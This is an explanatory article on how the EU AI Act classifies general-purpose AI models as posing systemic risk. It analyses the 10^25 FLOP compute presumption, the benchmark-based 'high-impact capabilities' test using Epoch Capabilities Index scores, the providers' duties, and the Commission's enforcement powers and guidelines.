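# Benchmarks and Indicators in the EU AI Act's Test for Systemic-Risk Models

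## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and what systemic-risk status adds

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of these rules apply to AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, to uses with minimal or no risk.

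Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Because these models have no single use to classify, their suppliers have duties regardless of what customers later do with them. All suppliers have a basic set of duties, and suppliers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models) have considerably more. Whether a model belongs in that class depends mainly on how capable it is compared with the most advanced models, and the Act lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for judging this. Systemic-risk models are a separate legal category from high-risk systems, and one company can have duties under both.

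### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

A company cannot easily check its own model against that wording. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission judged it unfeasible to list precisely the tasks and capabilities that would qualify, so it chose a proxy. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

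FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3, that make up a model's training. A machine that performs a million billion of them each second would need about three years to reach 10^23. The Commission favours this measure because it combines the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of training examples in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission estimates that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

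The range of tasks a model can perform overrides the training-compute threshold. The European Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose. Neither is a chess program trained with the same amount of compute. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It also calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may in future take benchmarks into account when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. This classification therefore raises the same difficulty as the systemic-risk test, because the Act describes what a model can do while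 the Commission measures the compute used to train it.

### The duties of every provider

Article 53 contains the basic tier. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and supply it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
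- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on an official template.

A provider established outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market. The technical documentation bears on classification because it covers the model's evaluation results and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the computational resources used in training. Both are evidence of whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and the regulator can request them from providers that say their models do not belong there.

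Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the parameters together with information on architecture and usage. The European Commission adds that the provider must not monetise the model. All providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

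Companies that adapt someone else's general-purpose AI model mostly don't take on a provider's obligations. Under the Commission's interpretation, they become providers themselves only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then they need to document only their changes and the new data they used.

### What systemic-risk status adds

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning roughly those at the level of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. The European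 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Systemic-risk status adds four duties to the basic tier, set out in Article 55, which is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

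The risk-assessment duty covers risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use, so a provider has to start assessing them before release. Providers can show they meet the four duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A provider that prefers its own methods has to persuade the Commission that they are adequate.

Systemic-risk status also cancels the open-source exemption. The table shows how the duties fall.

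| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model that qualifies as open-source | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
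| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for model and infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Classification as a systemic-risk model raises the number of main duties from four to eight for the provider of a closed model and from two to eight for an open-source provider, not counting the duty to appoint a representative. It therefore matters most to companies that publish their models' weights, though some of the added duties don't suit them well. For example, the European Commission describes the cybersecurity duty as partly a guard against theft. That protection is fully relevant before release, but there is little left to steal once anyone can download the model.

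Providers must also notify the Commission of their systemic-risk models. When a model meets the compute threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider has at most two weeks to do so.

### Who applies the rules

The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge, according to the definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* page. It doesn't need an office in Europe. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce Chapter V, and its AI Office does this work from day to day. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, appointed for two-year terms, and its remit includes model classification and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Joint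 Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, runs a pool of outside experts who advise the AI Office on how to classify models.

The AI Office is small for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had publicly urged the Commission to use its powers, put the number working on enforcement at about 35 and argued that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If the AI Office takes that advice, a good capability test would also help it decide which companies to assign staff to.

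### Fines and other sanctions

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the provider must have intentionally or negligently broken the relevant rules of the Act, withheld or falsified requested information, ignored a measure the Commission requested, or refused access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate.

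The maximum fine is the same for both tiers, but providers of systemic-risk models have more duties that they can be fined for breaching. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Before deciding, it must also give the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

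For a large developer, fines may be a lesser threat than the European Commission's other powers. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can require measures to reduce risk and request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers for cases where talks are not enough.

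### The timetable

The duties in both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began only on 2 August 2026. For the year in between, the Commission promised to treat companies that had signed the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that first offered a model in the EU in September 2025 had to comply from the first day.

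In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as The Brussels Times reported. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models still started on the original date.

In late August 2026, soon after gaining new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had stayed out of informal talks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways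 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further detail on recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about compute use and evaluation results, on which classification depends.

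### Benchmarks, indicators and the two ways into the class

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, testers might give several models the same 500 mathematics problems and count the correct answers. If one model solves 450 and another 300, the first ranks higher on mathematics of that kind. These scores alone do not establish how the models compare on other abilities or how dangerous they are.

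An indicator is any other measurable sign of a model's capability or impact. One example is the number of people who use a model, because a fault in a model with 50 million users can do more damage than the same fault in a model with few users. User numbers don't measure how well a model solves problems. Training compute is also an indicator, since it measures the computation used to train a model and is only indirect evidence of what the model can do.

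Under Article 51, the current text of which is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The second is if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, because it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to make that decision, which it says include capability evaluations, user numbers, scalability and access to tools.

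## What the law means by high-impact capabilities

A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities owes the extra duties even without a decision by the Commission. Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Act's preamble gives the same definition (*Recital 111*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk). Article 51(1)(a), in the Commission's consolidated text, doesn't specify which indicators and benchmarks to use.

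The definition is relative, so a model's status depends on how it compares with other models rather than on a list of required tasks or a minimum score. The class can therefore never be empty, because the best model always matches itself, even if it is harmless. A dangerous ability also doesn't in itself make a model's capabilities high-impact if the most advanced models are well past that level.

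The definition leaves open how close a model must come to count as a match, which models belong to the comparison group, who records their capabilities, whether one outstanding ability is enough, and on what date to compare. The Commission can settle some of these points by delegated act. Its guidelines on them so far deal mainly with the date.

### How close counts as a match

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no official role under the Act, but it helps show how much depends on the word "match". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes it by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single number, giving more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

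Epoch offers a rough guide to the size of those differences. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If five points still corresponded to a doubling, a model 15 points behind the leader could manage tasks about an eighth as long.

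Claude Fable 5 leads with 162.48 in the scores that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. The number of models that match it depends greatly on how one reads the law's definition of high-impact capabilities.

| Reading of "match" | Lowest qualifying score | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the leader | 162.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Within 5 points | 157.48 | 8 | 2 |
| Within 15 points | 147.48 | 53 | 11 |

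Requiring a model to equal the leader's score makes little sense, because the scores aren't precise enough. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the leader, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159.33 to 165.76, and three other models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) have intervals that include the leader's score. The Act also refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural, and the European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" them. This suggests a leading group, though the Commission hasn't indicated how large it is.

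With a five-point margin, all eight models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, misses by 0.36 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 0.15, both far less than the uncertainty in either score. A 15-point margin also includes Google, five Chinese developers (Moonshot among them), and models as old as o3-pro, from June 2025. The French developer Mistral AI still falls outside the margin because its best model is 20 points behind.

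Recital 111 links systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities". That wording favours a narrow margin over one that admits 53 models, but it provides no basis for choosing five points over, say, eight.

Some of Epoch's 53 entries may also be versions of the same model for the purposes of the Act. Epoch lists releases separately, whereas the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the initial training that gives a model its general abilities, as a single model.

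### Which models, and whose records

The Act's definition of general-purpose AI models excludes unreleased research models, so a more capable model that a laboratory keeps to itself shouldn't raise the threshold for high-impact capabilities. A model sold only outside the EU is no longer a research prototype, so it probably counts towards that threshold, but the definition doesn't settle the point.

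The word "recorded" implies that someone has measured the leading models and kept the results. The Act doesn't specify whose results count, and the choice can change which model ranks first. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 61 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. GPT-5.6 Sol was first on the ECI at the time, but Claude Fable 5 led that index by September.

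Some of this movement comes from Epoch's method, which recalculates all scores together as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has tested it again. In an earlier table, Claude Opus 4.7 was 4.98 points behind the leader, which was then GPT-5.5 Pro. In the September table it is 6.55 points behind Claude Fable 5, which was already in the earlier table. With a five-point margin, Claude Opus 4.7 would have dropped out of the group even though no stronger model had come out in between. A regulator that relied on such an index would have to specify the edition of the index as well as the margin.

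### One capability or many

The Act refers to "capabilities" without indicating whether a model has to match the leaders overall, in everything, or in any one field. Different models often lead in different fields. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* has scores from November 2026 that illustrate the problem:

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
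|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Fable and Mythos are two versions of one underlying model. If a model had to match the best score on all three benchmarks, none of these models would qualify. If matching the best score on any one benchmark were enough, Anthropic's and Google's models would qualify but GPT-6 Astra would not, even though it came second on two of the three. Neither result is sensible. A workable test would need either to accept scores within a set margin of the best on each benchmark or to combine the benchmarks.

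Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its combined index, the ECI, despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that is average overall but outstanding at breaking into computer systems could get an unremarkable general score, even though offensive cyber operations are among the systemic risks that the Commission names. A general score would therefore need at least some separate tests alongside it in the fields where the risks lie.

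### A level that moves

In paragraph 38 of its guidelines, the European Commission says it expects the level of capabilities that meets the definition to change over time, "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". When a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission will compare it with other models at the time of notification.

That time can come before training ends, because a provider that can foresee crossing the compute threshold has to notify the Commission in advance. The Commission then has to compare the model's forecast capabilities with those of the models available at the time. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model forecast to equal today's leader would be about seven points behind the new leader if it came out six months later. It would have counted as having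 high-impact capabilities based on the forecast, without ever matching the most advanced models on the market.

Models don't hold the lead for long. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model has since led for much more than three months. GPT-5 took the lead on its release in August 2025. Measured by the September 2026 scores, it lost the lead after two months, was more than five points behind after four, and was 12.5 points behind after just over a year.

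The present tense of Article 51 supports the view that a model must continue to have high-impact capabilities to stay in the systemic-risk class. On that view, GPT-5 stayed in the class for about four months if the margin is five points, and was still in it in September 2026 if the margin is 15. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh read the definition this way in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026) and call the result a "moving target problem". New releases push older models out of the class even though the older models are as risky as before and people use them in the same settings.

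The European Commission's guidelines fit better with the opposite view, that a model stays in the class once it has entered. When a provider disputes its model's capabilities, the only comparison date the guidelines give is the date of notification. They also describe only two ways for a model to leave the class. A provider can send arguments with its notification or, if the Commission has designated the model, ask for a reassessment after six months. Neither procedure suits a model that entered because of its capabilities and has since fallen behind newer models. The compute presumption doesn't weaken with age either, since the amount of computation used in training never goes down.

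As a result, the providers of two similar models can have different duties. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 149.24, about the same as GPT-5's, and was 12 points behind the leading model within a day of its release. Epoch estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. If both estimates are right, only GPT-5 is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

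This is defensible because society may have adapted to abilities that were new a year earlier, and the AI Office can't supervise every model that catches up with an old leader. But these are reasons for setting priorities, not evidence that the older abilities have become safe. Hacker and colleagues add that if progress stalls, many models would bunch together and it would be unclear which of them count as the most advanced. Progress hasn't stalled yet, judging by the ECI trend.

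### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

On the face of Article 51(1), high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. A model belongs to the class if it meets "any of the following conditions", and having these capabilities is one of them. The European Commission reads the article the same way in paragraphs 26 and 27 of its guidelines, which place a model in the class from the moment it meets either condition. Recital 111 also supports this reading, since it treats a model with high-impact capabilities as one that presents systemic risks.

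Hacker and colleagues argue from the purpose of the rules that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. If capability alone were enough, they reason, a highly capable model would be classified as a systemic-risk model even if near-perfect safeguards meant that it posed no systemic risk.

Article 52(2) gives them some support. It allows a provider to argue that its model meets the requirement but, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In paragraph 33, the European Commission accepts that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks and that there may be exceptions, so even the Commission doesn't treat capability as conclusive in every case.

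Paragraph 40 of the guidelines does rule out the example of the well-guarded model. Safeguards that a provider has built or plans to build are not grounds for leaving the class. The provider can count them towards its duty to reduce systemic risk, but the duty remains. This seems right, because safeguards can fail or weaken, and a provider that left the class because of them would no longer have to evaluate the model for systemic risk or report serious incidents. The guidelines don't give an example of a characteristic that would qualify, which leaves the exception with rather little content.

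The two readings differ in practice mostly in who has to prove what. Under the Commission's reading, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as one with systemic risk, and the provider must show why it is an exception. If Hacker and colleagues are right, nobody can classify a model without also finding that it presents systemic risk, which benchmark scores alone wouldn't establish.

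Their reading also depends on what Article 3(65) means by a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. They consider three possibilities:

- The type of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The type of risk exists in many models, but it is significantly greater in the most advanced ones. Help with making biological weapons would qualify if the newest models gave an attacker much more of it than older ones did.
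- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have but share with others, such as writing text. This would bring in large-scale discrimination and false statements by chatbots.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the Act requires a significantly greater risk in the most advanced models. This reading fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. They point out the odd consequence that a severe risk doesn't count as systemic if it is roughly equal in old and new models. They propose that the law use "systemic risk" to describe the danger and a separate set of thresholds to decide which models carry the duties. One suggested threshold is a minimum level of capability on benchmarks. If lawmakers set that as a fixed score, a model would no longer lose its status because a competitor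 released a better model.

A model may not need high-impact capabilities to be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model whose "impact" is equivalent to such capabilities, and recital 111 mentions significant impact on the internal market due to reach as an alternative to capability. A widely used model of middling ability could therefore qualify, although Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

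### What a benchmark has to predict

Recital 111 also sets a standard for thresholds, tools and benchmarks, which should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". A recital doesn't bind providers by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret a law, and this standard is the closest thing in the text to a test for choosing benchmarks. It gives no figure for "strong", such as a correlation or an acceptable rate of wrong classifications.

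A broad index such as the ECI is a plausible predictor of generality and capability, since Epoch AI designed it to capture an ability that is useful across many tasks, much as an IQ test does. But developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Such an index could therefore make some open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are.

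Systemic risk is much harder to predict from such scores. According to the recital, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which would make a good measure of capability a measure of risk too. But Hacker and colleagues cite harms that don't fit this premise, including sexualised fake images made with image models far behind the frontier. If systemic risk means a significantly greater risk than less advanced models pose, the relevant evidence is how much more an attacker can achieve with a new model than with an old one, which a general score doesn't measure.

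The recital allows other evidence, such as the number of users a model may reach and how its provider will place it on the market. It also states that the model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after release, when companies start working with it. A benchmark result at the time of notification therefore has to serve as evidence of abilities that nobody may have observed yet.

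## The training-compute presumption and the power to add benchmarks

Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the JRC, puts the cost of that much computation at roughly $7 million.

A provider can contest the presumption but has to supply the evidence. A model trained with less compute than the threshold is not presumed to lack high-impact capabilities. It can still have them under Article 51(1)(a), but someone has to show this by other means.

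### What providers have to count

Developers train a model in stages, and the Act counts the compute from all the stages together. The European Commission's general rule, set out in the annex to its guidelines, is that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
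| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer later discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training of existing parameters that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would have left out synthetic data that can be reused to train other models, though they acknowledged that recital 111 includes synthetic data in the total.

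The exemption for parent models may matter more. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and can pick up some of its abilities with a fraction of the training compute. The small model's total can therefore stay under the threshold even if its parent's was far above it.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average share of that peak achieved

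Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission's annex uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip. If the chips ran for 70 days at 40% of their peak, the total would be about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The 70 days and the 40% are assumptions, but both are within the usual range the study reports for large training runs.

The architecture-based method starts from the model's design. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For many language models this gives a simple approximation:

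training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Providers may use either method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues wanted them to report both results and take the geometric mean, because the methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models.

The 30% margin matters for models near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

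### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for its largest model:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. Erben and colleagues made a more detailed count that includes the extra computation for long texts and got 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula gives a close estimate here.

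DeepSeek-V3 needs more care because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's technical report gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using the active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. With all 671 billion parameters, the same formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold, so whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on which parameter count is used.

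The Commission's annex defines the parameter count as the total number of parameters, but offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, providers should count the operations the model actually performs, which gives the lower figure. Erben and colleagues recommend the same.

DeepSeek later built its reasoning model R1 from V3. According to Erben and colleagues, this later training accounted for about 20% of R1's compute, which would bring the total to roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if V3 and R1 count as a single model, as the Commission's guidelines suggest, the total is well below the threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on three times as many tokens without reaching that threshold.

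### Companies that modify another provider's model

For companies that adapt someone else's model, the Commission tied its one-third rule to the original model's training compute because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one.

If a modification exceeds the one-third threshold and the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The company that modified it must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

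A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than it takes to trigger the presumption for a new model. The research institute AllenAI made its own version of the model, Tülu 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that one step, which trained the model on preferred answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some 25,000 times less than the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

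A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 floating-point operations instead, if the original is a systemic-risk model. This lowers the threshold for companies modifying a very large model whose provider keeps its compute secret.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just under the main threshold. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 5 × 10^23. Together they have used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the second company has used far less than a third of the original compute. By the Commission's criterion it isn't a provider, so neither company has to notify.

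### Why compute, and what it misses

The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can run benchmarks only once a model exists. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check the figure without seeing a model's design, and that a high threshold mostly affects well-funded companies.

Compute is also related to capability. The study reproduces data on 231 language models, in which models with larger training runs predicted the next token better. The relationship is looser for abilities that people care about. Compute predicts average performance across many benchmarks reasonably well but is unreliable for individual tasks.

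A small amount of additional training can greatly improve a model's performance. In one experiment the study cites, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Reasoning models also do better when they use more compute to answer a question, which the training total doesn't include. Better algorithms and data also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability.

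The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, and that neither the EU's threshold nor the 10^26 threshold in a US executive order had a clear scientific justification. In response, Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their figures. But they think the EU threshold only has to pick out the largest training runs, because the Commission can designate a smaller model individually if it poses systemic risk.

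This is a good defence of compute as a first filter. But the Commission has to decide case by case on the models this filter misses, and it needs other evidence of capability to know which models to assess.

### Checking a provider's figure

The process starts with the provider's own estimate, so a provider could avoid it by reporting too little or nothing. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for the same model. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study's example of an implausible gap is more than tenfold. A provider that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 could pass such a check.

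Cloud companies have better evidence because their billing and performance records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. However, about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the study considers these records legally difficult to obtain. It suggests that providers could volunteer the records as proof, and it also proposes protected channels for whistleblowers.

Benchmark scores tend to rise with training compute, so the AI Office could also use them to identify models that do unusually well for their reported compute. A high score could only start an inquiry, because an efficient model and one with under-reported compute would look alike. The inquiry would be useful even if the reported figure is accurate, since the AI Office would have found a model that may have high-impact capabilities despite being below the compute threshold.

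Open-source models are harder to check because their providers don't have to keep the technical documentation that records training compute if the model is below the threshold. The Commission can still request information.

### Whether to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They found that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which makes it hard to plan staffing around the current threshold.

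Better algorithms are a reason to lower the training-compute threshold, since less compute now produces the same capability. Growing training runs, limited staff and society's adaptation to older models are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues give more weight to the reasons for raising it because a lower threshold would cover many old models.

The study's proposed figure would remove the presumption from Llama 3.1 405B and, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 is right, from GPT-5. GPT-5 had taken the lead on Epoch's capability index only two months before the study came out in October 2025. A threshold that excludes the leading model can't serve the purpose of Article 51(2) unless another measure covers that model.

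### The power to add benchmarks

Lawmakers expected the compute threshold to become outdated. Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change.

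The word "shall" makes this a duty, but the Commission has considerable room to decide when the condition is met. Paragraph 1 contains no numerical threshold to amend, so a benchmark with a cut-off score would be an addition to the test. EU law confines delegated acts to non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission probably couldn't use one to substitute a fixed list of dangerous abilities for the comparison with the most advanced models.

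Article 97, as enacted in 2024, lays down the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts appointed by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from one of them is enough to stop the act.
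4. The act enters into force if neither objects, or earlier if both confirm that they won't.

The Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

Recent models have led Epoch's index for about three months at most. A score chosen to match the best model could therefore be out of date by the time the act takes effect. An act that specified a method, such as a margin behind the leading models on a named set of benchmarks, would last longer.

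### A frontier-level model below the threshold

Article 52(1), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, ties the two-week notification duty to the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a) and does not limit the duty to models above 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's guidelines are narrower. Under footnotes 6 and 7, only two things trigger notification until a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks and indicators, and both are measured in compute. The first is passing the compute threshold in Article 51(2), which footnote 6 evidently miscites as Article 52(1). The second is modifying a model with high-impact capabilities using enough compute to pass the one-third threshold.

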